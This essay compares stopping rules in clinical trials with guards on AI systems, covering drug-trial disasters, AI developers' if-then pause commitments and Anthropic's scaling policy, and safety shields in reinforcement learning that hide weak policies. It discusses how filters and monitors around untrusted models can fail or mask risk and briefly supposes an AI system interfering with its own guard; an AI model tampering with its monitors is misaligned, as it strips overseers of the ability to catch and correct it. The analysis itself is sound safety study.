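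Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in two trials of the same design, known as 301 and 302. Halfway through, the board was to declare futility if each trial had a conditional power (the chance of a significant final result) below 20%. The calculation pooled the data from the two trials. Wittes gives these figures for the high dose:

| | Trial 301 | Trial 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Result compared with placebo | 18% worse | 15% better |
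| Conditional power from pooled data | 0% | 12% |
| Conditional power from the trial's own data | 0% | 59% |

The gap between 12% and 59% comes almost entirely from the assumption about future patients. Pooling the two results nearly cancels them, which amounts to assuming that the drug will do nothing for those patients. By the usual formula, a trial that is halfway through with a z-score of 1.5 has a conditional power of about 10% on that assumption and 59% if its own trend continues.

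The pooled figures met the futility criterion, and Biogen ended both trials in March 2019. A later analysis with more data showed that patients on the high dose in trial 302 had declined 22% less than those on placebo, but it still showed no benefit in trial 301. Biogen then applied for approval. The FDA acknowledged that the company had followed its plan, but thought it would have been better not to declare futility. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval in November 2020. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain. Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

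The case doesn't show whether stopping the two aducanumab trials was a mistake, partly because ending them early left open whether the drug works. The rule either ended trials that might have proved an effective drug works or spared patients a useless one with a risk of brain swelling. The case does count against the rule itself. Pooling is sensible when two trials of one drug roughly agree, because the average is then a better guide than either trial alone. The plan also needed a provision for trials with opposite results.

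The board followed the plan exactly, and Wittes thinks it shouldn't have. She says the same of a pimavanserin trial that stopped for benefit after crossing its boundary. That trial tested the drug for psychosis in people with several kinds of dementia. In June 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 9–3 against recommending it for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. Wittes advises never making a futility rule binding, and not stopping too early for futility when a treatment may take time to work.

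### Holding one's nerve

Snowdon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2018), in *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, interviewed 18 people who had served on boards for trials in newborn intensive care, as part of the BRACELET Study. Most deaths in these trials occur within weeks, but doctors can't assess severe disability until a child is about two. A board may therefore see that fewer babies are dying on a new treatment long before it can tell whether more of the survivors are disabled.

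Several interviewees talked about holding or losing one's nerve. One neonatologist recalled a board that stopped a trial after two adverse events, as he remembered it, though the statistics didn't justify stopping. A statistician said that the first result to cross a threshold is "almost bound to be a blip". Another said that boards would let a trial run much longer after a hint of benefit than after a hint of harm, even if the written rules treated the two alike. A third thought this asymmetry was right and pointed out that many protocols include it.

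Boards also face pressure to keep a trial going, because a trial that stops on weak evidence may not change what doctors do. One member thought it might be justifiable, though awful, to let more deaths accumulate so that the result would convince doctors and protect babies for years to come. Another saw no conflict between convincing doctors and protecting the next patient in the trial, because he thought evidence that wouldn't convince doctors outside the trial isn't clear enough to decide that patient's treatment either. His argument works when doctors are reasonable, but less well when they are slow to change for bad reasons, because the board may then know quite well which treatment it would choose for the next baby.

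Boards sometimes weigh considerations that would be hard to put into any rule. In one trial the new treatment looked mildly beneficial, but the trial was already using every facility in the UK that could provide it. Stopping would have changed which babies received the treatment without increasing their number, so the board let the trial continue. Other board members described steering committees that had rejected a board's recommendation to stop. One member came to think that a board is only a small group of people with particular opinions, and that others should sometimes challenge it.

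The interviews are good evidence about what serving on a monitoring board feels like. One member, for example, was still troubled by her board's earlier votes to continue a trial that it later stopped. The interviews are weaker evidence about whether the decisions were sound, because the interviewees were recalling confidential meetings. A reader can't check whether the board that "lost its nerve" had seen something dangerous.

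### Good decisions and lucky ones

Stanev (2016), in *Quantitative Framework for Retrospective Assessment of Interim Decisions in Clinical Trials*, argues that a good outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for a monitoring board's decision to be good. He calls a decision "right" if it follows from the trial's rule and "good" if the board has a principled justification that it could explain to others. By that standard, the decision to stop the aducanumab trials was right but may not have been good.

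To assess a monitoring board's decision, Stanev lists the actions the board could have taken, what might be true of the treatment, the foreseeable consequences of each action, and the other stopping rules available. The decision is permissible if it is the best option by at least one reasonable criterion. He evaluates the choice of stopping rule separately from the board's decision under it, because a board can faithfully apply a bad rule.

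His example has 100 patients with HIV, 20 of whom join a trial, ten on each treatment. The other 80 get whichever treatment the trial favors. Suppose the new treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%. If the board stops the trial halfway and chooses the new treatment, the expected loss is one recovery, among the five patients who have had the old one. If the board waits until the end and then chooses the new treatment, the expected loss is two recoveries, but if it stops halfway and wrongly keeps the old treatment, the expected loss is 19.

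Stanev then compared a strict rule, similar to O'Brien-Fleming, with a Bayesian one. When he measured loss by the number of patients who got the worse treatment, the Bayesian rule did better unless the new treatment was only slightly superior. When he instead assigned the same penalty to any wrong conclusion, the strict rule did better unless the new treatment was far superior. Two board members who agree about all the data could therefore disagree about stopping because they define loss differently.

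Stanev's test for permissibility seems too lenient, because an analyst with enough criteria to choose from could justify almost any decision. He accepts that the reconstruction may not match what the board was thinking. But he is surely right that a board can reach the right answer by luck, and AML12 is probably an example. At the second review in 1998, the data were about 20 times more likely if the fifth course cut the death rate by 20% than if it did nothing. A board member who had started out giving that modest benefit a one in ten chance, with no effect as the only alternative, should by then have put it at about 70%.

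The board argued that a reduction of 45% or more was implausible, which was a good reason to doubt the size of the benefit but a much weaker reason to doubt that there was any. Continuing the trial was still sensible, because a small benefit might not have been worth another course of toxic chemotherapy. The decision would have been just as good if the fifth course had turned out to save some lives, although far fewer people would now cite it as an example of good judgment.

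Outcomes over many decisions can show whether boards that argue well also judge well, because luck should roughly even out. If most of the early benefits that boards dismissed as too good to be true later shrank or vanished, that would be evidence of skill. Checking this would require a full list of such decisions, including the dull and embarrassing ones, and a record of what each board expected at the time. The conviction scores from the estrogen trial come close to such a record, but members rated how strongly they favored continuing rather than what they thought the trial would find.

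## When a stopping rule justifies a risky attempt

Many trials would be hard to defend if nobody were ready to stop them. The treatment might kill people, no one knows how often, and part of the case for starting is that a monitoring board will be watching. AI developers reason in much the same way when they run a model they don't fully trust behind a filter. An attempt that is too risky by itself may be worth making with a guard if four things are true:

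1. Harm shows before it becomes severe.
2. The guard notices it.
3. Stopping limits the loss.
4. The people in charge obey the stopping rule.

(The argument also assumes that the design leaves its guard alone, which a drug always does and an AI system might not.)

The guard works only if all four conditions hold. If each holds in 90% of the cases that would otherwise end in disaster, independently of the others, the guard prevents about 66% of the disasters. If each holds in 85%, it prevents about 52%. Whether either figure is good enough depends on the stakes.

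### How good the guard has to be

Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 30. Without a guard, its average value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6,

so it isn't worth making. Now suppose a guard stops 80% of the failures early, and each stop costs 3. The average value becomes

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30) = +2.64,

and the guard licenses the attempt. If the guard catches a share c of the failures, the value is −6 + 10.8c, which is zero when c is about 56%. A guard whose four premises each hold 90% of the time would be good enough, and one at 85% would not.

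A guard will also stop some attempts that would have succeeded. Each of these false stops reduces the payoff by 13, the lost gain of 10 plus the 3 lost by stopping. With an 80% catch rate, the guard could stop about a third of the good attempts before making a risky attempt was no longer worthwhile.

The catch rate is usually a guess. Suppose a guard caught 80% of failures in a company's tests, but the company thinks there is an even chance that it would catch only 30% of real ones. The expected catch rate is then 55%, just below break-even, so the company shouldn't go ahead.

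Larger losses require a better guard. If the loss from failure is 300 instead of 30, the guard has to catch 96% of failures, and if it is 3,000, the guard has to catch 99.6%. An argument that justifies risking a database may therefore not justify risking a catastrophe, even with a much better guard.

A guard can also change which design is best. Suppose a bolder design doubles the original stakes, so that it gains 20 or loses 60. Without a guard, its value is −12, twice as bad as the cautious design. With the guard, its value is +6.24 if a stop still costs 3, or +5.28 if that cost doubles too. Both values are higher than the cautious design's +2.64 with the guard, so a company with a good guard has a reason to choose the design that would do worse without one.

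A guard that makes a risky attempt worthwhile on average can still lead to disasters that would not otherwise have happened. A sensible company wouldn't make the attempt until it had the guard, and 8% of guarded attempts end in the full loss of 30, or of 60 with the bolder design.

### Three drug trials that went wrong

The first trials of a drug in people depend heavily on this argument, because healthy volunteers take a risk with no prospect of better health. These trials typically involve 20 to 80 volunteers, who take rising doses in groups of three to six (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018, *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*).

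The argument usually seems to hold. At Pfizer's own test sites, 11,028 volunteers took experimental drugs between 2004 and 2011, with 34 serious adverse events, none of them life-threatening. But most of those drugs may have been harmless at those doses, so it's hard to know how much of this safety record to credit to the stopping rules. We can learn more from the rare disasters about what a stopping rule can and can't do.

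In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Its developer hoped to treat autoimmune diseases and a type of cancer. In *TGN1412*, Attarwala (2010) reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that the volunteers received a dose 500 times smaller. Their T cells still released a flood of cytokines, the signaling proteins that drive inflammation. All six went into intensive care with multiple organ failure, and all survived.

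The harm did show early, but the investigators had left too little time between volunteers to act on it. By Attarwala's account, the first volunteer was already reacting when the sixth received the drug. The investigators were slow to recognize a cytokine reaction, even though their own brochure had mentioned the possibility. Stopping could protect only the volunteers still waiting for the antibody, and soon there were none left. It could not help those who had already received the antibody, because doctors had no way to remove it.

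Fialuridine, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health were testing against hepatitis B, failed in a different way. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher, and 43 patients had taken it for two or four weeks in a pilot study with no sign of liver damage at the time. In the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients developed severe liver damage anyway. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

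The researchers seem to have done all they could once the first patient fell ill. They noticed the problem and stopped at once, but the drug had probably been damaging the DNA of the patients' mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, for weeks before anyone could tell. The stopping rule did not catch the harm in time for any of those seven patients.

The clean pilot study was evidence only against harms that appear within about a month. In a later study, woodchucks with hepatitis B began losing weight and showing mitochondrial damage around the twelfth week. A longer animal study might have revealed the danger before any patient took the drug, but a stricter stopping rule probably wouldn't have.

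The drug BIA 10-2474 raised levels of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Karakunnel and colleagues report that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without safety concerns. In January 2016, in the French city of Rennes, six healthy volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth day one of them fell ill and went to the hospital. The others received another dose the next morning, and French health inspectors later criticized the organizers for this. Several of them developed severe neurological symptoms, and the volunteer who had fallen ill first died.

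Each dose was half of a single dose that other people had taken safely, but over five days the doses added up to two and a half times that safe dose. Single doses were a poor guide to repeated ones. The organizers also didn't act on a warning they had overnight. Skipping the sixth dose might not have spared the other volunteers, since researchers still didn't know exactly how the drug did its damage when Karakunnel and colleagues wrote about it. But a serious illness in one of six healthy people was ample reason to wait.

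### Sentinel dosing

Sentinel dosing is the usual fix for what went wrong with TGN1412. Investigators give the drug to one volunteer first, often alongside another who gets a placebo, and wait to see what happens before treating the rest of the group.

The length of the wait between volunteers affects how many receive the drug before anyone knows of a harm. If the harm takes time d to appear and volunteers receive the drug at intervals of i, that number is roughly 1 + d/i. For a harm that takes an hour to appear, ten-minute intervals would expose a whole group of six, while a day's wait after the first volunteer would expose only one.

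Sentinel dosing would probably have reduced the number of people TGN1412 injured from six to one, though it would not have helped the sentinel. It works this well only when a drug harms nearly everyone who takes it. If a drug seriously harms 30% of people, giving it to six volunteers at once would harm 1.8 of them on average. Giving it to one sentinel first, and then to the other five together if all goes well, lowers the average only to 1.35, because the sentinel has a 70% chance of being unharmed. Treating one person at a time and stopping after the first harm would lower it to 0.88, but the trial would take much longer.

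The wait may be impractical when harm is slow to appear. A sentinel for fialuridine would have had to take the drug for about three months before anyone else started. A sentinel for BIA 10-2474 would have had to complete the whole course of repeated doses, since a single dose had already proved misleading.

After the death in Rennes, European regulators revised their guideline on first trials in people. Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues (2018) describe the new version, which came into force in February 2018, in *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Investigators must now state a maximum duration of dosing for every group and a maximum exposure to the drug, and they should review the results from earlier groups before raising the dose. The guideline also includes advice on stopping criteria.

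David Jones, a toxicologist at the UK medicines regulator, warned at the same meeting that this might not be enough. He thought people in the field tended not to count an effect as harmful if it came from the drug's intended action, and that another tragedy like the one in Rennes would remain possible until that changed. Investigators who think this way could take a warning as a sign that the drug was working.

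Cancer researchers often use a rule that assumes some patients will have serious side effects. In the traditional "3 + 3" design, which Karakunnel and colleagues describe, three patients take a dose. If none of them has a serious side effect, the next three take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose. Once two patients at the same dose have serious side effects, the researchers go back to the dose below.

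If a dose causes such side effects in a share p of patients, the chance that the researchers go higher is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The chance that the rule lets a dose through is 91% when p is 10%, 49% when it is 30% and 17% when it is 50%. The rule is therefore quite likely to let a rather toxic dose through. This is tolerable mainly because each step up is small and doctors are on hand to treat the side effects.

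### Promises to pause AI development

AI developers have promised to treat more capable models somewhat like higher doses. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, called these promises if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have specific protections in place, and must delay deployment or development if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that could guide someone without expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

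Karnofsky defends these commitments largely on practical grounds. People can accept the same promise whether they expect such models soon or never, because it requires little until the capability appears. The promise also gives testers something specific to look for and helps companies plan which protections they will need and when.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in 2023 that people who want a pause should use these policies to specify what would end it. He also thought that companies would give up possible future profits more readily than current ones. For models that might be able to take control from people, he wanted companies to state in their policies that nobody yet knew what evidence of safety would be enough. Development would then have to stop until researchers found out.

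The four premises are much harder to establish here than in a drug trial. Developers can't run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to make a real weapon with and without the model's help, so they rely on substitutes such as questions about biology. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that the capability is near, but he concedes that tests may never fully rule the capability out. He also thinks that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, and that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He saw these commitments partly as prototypes for regulation.

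Critics feared that the promises would mainly be used to justify more scaling, the building of larger and more capable models, because a company that has promised to stop later can cite that promise to anyone who wants it to stop now. Supporters of an immediate pause also pointed out that a company which pauses "until" it thinks its model is safe still competes with everyone else, so it has reasons to avoid pausing and, if it does pause, to resume as soon as it can. They wanted outsiders to decide whether work could continue.

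The critics are right that nobody should treat an unenforceable promise as a working guard. Even a weak promise adds some protection if companies would have scaled anyway, but it reduces protection if it reassures regulators or employees who would otherwise have stopped them.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's promise to pause is a useful test because the company made it early and later withdrew it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk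 acceptable.

The promise did have some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, including filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company says in Anthropic (2026), its account of the policy's first two and a half years, that the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards. It also says that when tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, which is how a rule for stopping harm should work. But the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the company never had to choose between the promise and a long pause.

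On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unconditional promise. Its announcement doesn't mention the pause pledge, but it gives three reasons for the rewrite:

- Anthropic's tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
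- One company might be unable to provide the protections that the most capable models would need. A report by the RAND Corporation had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels of protection to be easy to reach, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

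Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

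Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors' progress. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may go ahead without that argument if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Outside reviewers can publish criticism, but they can't stop a model. A trial's monitoring board usually can't stop the trial by itself either, but it meets during the trial to decide whether to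 recommend stopping.

Anthropic's point about rivals has some merit, and it can change the earlier arithmetic considerably. Declining the attempt was worth 0 because nothing then happened. Suppose instead that a rival would make the same attempt with no guard, and that everyone would share the result. Declining is then worth −6, and going ahead with any working guard, however poor, is better than that. The break-even catch rate falls from 56% to zero, so the rival's recklessness justifies the attempt regardless of how good the guard is.

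That calculation assumes the rival would behave the same way whatever Anthropic did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even if it also encourages them to adopt better safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks a leading company can move others toward better practices. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is causing part of the danger it cites as a reason to continue.

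Events in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to notice that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy sets one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress by automating research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's private figures and calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

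On November 10 Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It also acknowledged that it had previously recognized such a speedup only afterward. Acting on a forecast makes sense when the evidence arrives late, but outsiders can't check this forecast because Anthropic hasn't published enough of the evidence behind it. Meeting the threshold doesn't require the company to stop. Its plans for that point include more security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and outside review of its risk reports.

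Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on November 30 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had triggered the decision, and the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the field needs to slow down.

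Anthropic paused voluntarily, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so a short delay may cost a company less than many people fear. The pause is weaker evidence that Anthropic would obey a rule it disliked, because the company chose when to pause and will decide when to resume.

Amodei has also proposed something close to sentinel dosing for AI. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. As with a drug, the wait helps only against problems that appear before it ends. Fialuridine's first victim fell ill in the thirteenth week, about when even a 90-day wait would have ended.

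### The climbing argument

Guards might also make AI more dangerous in the long run. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her only makes the fall worse. They apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

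- **Certain Failure:** AI will have a safety failure at some point.
- **Getting Worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- **Comparison:** With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- **Common Decency:** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present as a puzzle an argument that we shouldn't make AI safer, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to choose a premise to give up. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't later become more dangerous.

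Optimists deny that failure is certain. To answer the argument, they need safety to improve faster than the danger grows, because making failures rarer only delays the first one. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve that fast. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety takes very precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if people use AI to improve safety, protection may match danger on average, but a bad fluctuation will eventually come when AI is very powerful.

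Others accept that AI will fail but reject the premise that failures must get worse. They hope to soften the fall, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same three problems limit these measures too, and that nobody can reverse a death. Softening measures may also spread out the timing of failures, which can raise the average harm. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the number of steps AI has climbed. Failing at step 5 does 25 units of harm, while an even chance of failing at step 1 or step 9 does 41 on average, even though the average step is still 5. Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them, and could be a great idea.

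The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. One is that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make each later climb worse too. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious first failure would end all climbing for good. Another reply is that the benefits of AI might outweigh an eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, because AI powerful enough to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

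People who think catastrophe is inevitable reply instead that we should still prevent the smaller disasters along the way. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but they doubt that an AI catastrophe is as certain as the later attacks, or as unrelated to what happens earlier. A small disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, while a good safety record might attract investment and bring the catastrophe sooner. They accept that the AI case is complicated.

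The climbing argument is harder to dismiss than it first seems, because guards really can have this effect. In the earlier example, the guard turned an attempt that nobody should make into one with an 8% chance of disaster, and then gave the company a reason to double the stakes. But the argument depends heavily on whether the climb ever ends. Suppose AI climbs one step a year, and the first failure again does harm equal to the square of the step. Each step has a 50% chance of failure without safety measures and a 10% chance with them. The expected harm from the first failure is then:

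| When the climb ends | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 steps | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| After 5 steps | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| After 10 steps | 5.9 | 19.1 |
| Only when AI fails | 6 | 190 |

If only a failure ends the climb, safety measures make the expected harm about 32 times worse. If developers stop after three steps, and AI does no harm after that, the same measures cut it by more than half. These figures leave out harm from any later failures and the benefits of AI, which would favor climbing further.

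A filter that blocks individual mistakes can make the next risky step easier to take, while a rule that ends the attempt makes it harder to continue. Cancer researchers use both kinds of protection. Good medical care lets them try higher doses, and the 3 + 3 rule requires them to lower the dose after two serious side effects. A promise to pause could do the same for AI, but only if developers keep it when stopping becomes expensive.

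## When a guard hides a weak design

Masking happens when someone credits a design with a record that the guard produced, and so underestimates how risky the design would be without the guard. The manager who wanted to drop Agent B's command filter after 1,000 clean tasks made this mistake.

An engineer who keeps the filter on because they know Agent B's unguarded risk is 1 in 100 relies on the guard honestly. The engineer and the manager face the same chance of disaster until one of them changes something, as the manager might by removing the filter or moving the agent to a system the filter doesn't cover. Masking depends on what people believe about the system, so examining the system alone can't reveal it. A better guard makes the mistake easier to make, because fewer accidents get through to expose the weak design.

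Something similar can happen during training, even if nobody misreads a record. Many robot controllers learn by trial and error, and engineers often put them behind a filter so that they don't break anything while they learn. The training algorithm may then reward the controller for results that the filter produced, in which case the filter helps cause the controller's weakness as well as hide it.

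### Learning behind a shield

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by making actions more likely when high rewards follow them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed adding a shield, a filter that engineers compute in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

One of their examples is a 100-liter hot water tank. With the valve open, water flows in at one to two liters a second, and up to one liter a second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The policy has to learn to save energy, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve could add six liters before it can close again, so the shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 liters.

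Each step of training then works like this:

1. The policy receives the water level and proposes an open or closed valve.
2. The shield passes on a safe proposal unchanged and replaces an unsafe one.
3. The valve follows the shield's output, the water level changes, and the energy used determines the reward.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy using that reward.

If the policy proposes opening the valve at 97 liters, the shield keeps it closed and nothing overflows. That proposal earns the same reward as a proposal to keep the valve closed, so the reward does not steer the policy toward the safe one. The policy could propose opening the valve at every level above 93 liters and still have a perfect safety record.

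Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledged that if unsafe proposals earn the reward of the action that replaced them, the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", so the shield has to stay on after training. They also considered punishing the policy for each proposal the shield replaced, but found no guarantee that it would then give up every unsafe action. Keeping the shield on, as they advise, is an honest way to rely on it.

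A shield can also act before the policy chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls this a pre-shield because it removes unsafe options in advance, whereas a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Behind a pre-shield, the policy can't propose opening the valve at 97 liters, but it also doesn't learn why that would be a bad idea. Both kinds of shield need a correct model of the environment.

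### Different proposals, same action

The problem is easier to see when the policy chooses a number, such as a speed. A common type of filter executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. If u is the proposal, the filter finds the safe action v that minimizes

½‖v − u‖².

Suppose a robot near a wall can safely move at no more than 1 meter per second, and moving faster earns a higher reward. The guard reduces any faster proposal to 1 meter per second, so proposals of 1, 2 and 5 all result in the same action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the reward gives no incentive to lower a proposal of 5.

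Many algorithms make this worse by training a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward each proposal will lead to. Below 1 meter per second, faster proposals earn more reward. A critic that extends this pattern to higher speeds will rate 5 meters per second above 1, and the policy will learn to propose 5.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the guard's correction. Suppose the guard reduces proposed speeds of 2 and 5 meters per second to 1. At a penalty of 0.5 for each meter per second of correction, the first proposal would lose 0.5 and the second would lose 2, so the slower proposal becomes more attractive again. Markgraf and colleagues cite studies in which policies trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with fixed penalties or none.

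Even with a penalty, the training data contain few situations in which a collision is about to happen, because the filter keeps the robot out of them. Without the filter, the policy may drift into such a situation and have no experience of getting out of it.

### Two experiments from 2022

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether a policy could learn to be safe behind a shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield blocked moves that were likely to end in a collision. They trained a deliberately reckless agent in four ways, and each version played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it. The "informed" shields in the table also penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked move.

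| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed nearly the same, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Without it, the agent that trained with no shield won 172 more games than the one that trained behind an ordinary shield. The agent with the most wins behind the shield came third without it. The right-hand column alone therefore gives no good basis for choosing which agent to run unshielded.

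The training results would also have been misleading, because all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one while learning. Penalties helped, but not enough, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this may be because a blocked move often comes several steps before the collision it might lead to, which makes the lesson harder to learn. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one after training.

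Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found a partial exception. Their agents learned six tasks on a grid, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a robot they couldn't always see. Some trained behind a pre-shield for 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was on at any moment fell slowly from 1 to 0. These are the average numbers of safety violations per task, with 5,000 training episodes and at most one violation in each:

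| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agents violated the safety rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Phasing the shield out worked far better, probably because the agents experienced a few bad outcomes while the shield still prevented most. The 27 violations would be acceptable in a simulation, but not if each one injured somebody.

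In the Snake study, agents that started behind a shield did worse than agents that never had one, but in Carr's study they had about half as many violations. Carr's agents kept learning after they lost the shield, which the Snake agents couldn't do. Carr's tasks were also so difficult that unshielded agents often failed to find the goal, so the shield gave the others a head start.

### Robots that collided in 98.3% of episodes

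*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (November 2026) gives the clearest evidence so far of how much a filter can hide. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin trained teams of simulated robots to cross an arena with obstacles in the middle. The robots started on a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side, so their paths all crossed.

The filter limited how quickly a robot could approach anything it might hit. If h is the remaining distance outside a safety margin, the simplest version of the rule is

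rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. If α is 1 per second, two robots that are half a meter outside the margin can approach each other at no more than half a meter per second. The limit tightens as they get closer, so they never cross the margin.

This filter was worth trying to remove because it needs every robot's position and proposed action, and it calculates all the corrections together. With 20 robots, this takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between decisions. A robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds, however large the team is.

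Gadipudi and colleagues compared several training methods on their hardest task, with three robots and four obstacles, and then tried the same policies on teams of 16. Every test was without the filter. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm that uses a critic to rate the policy's proposals. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from the actions the robots actually executed. The results are averages over three training runs of each method, with 100 test episodes per run:

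| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching their goals, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

The SAC policy had learned the task perfectly but left almost all collision avoidance to the filter. Learning only from executed actions removed most of the collisions, as the aliasing explanation predicts. An IQL policy never gets credit for a dangerous proposal that the filter corrected.

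Distillation supplied the missing situations. At each training step, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial states in which robots were close to a collision, calculated what the filter would do there, and trained the policy to imitate it. These states existed only in the calculation, so no robot had to come close to a real collision.

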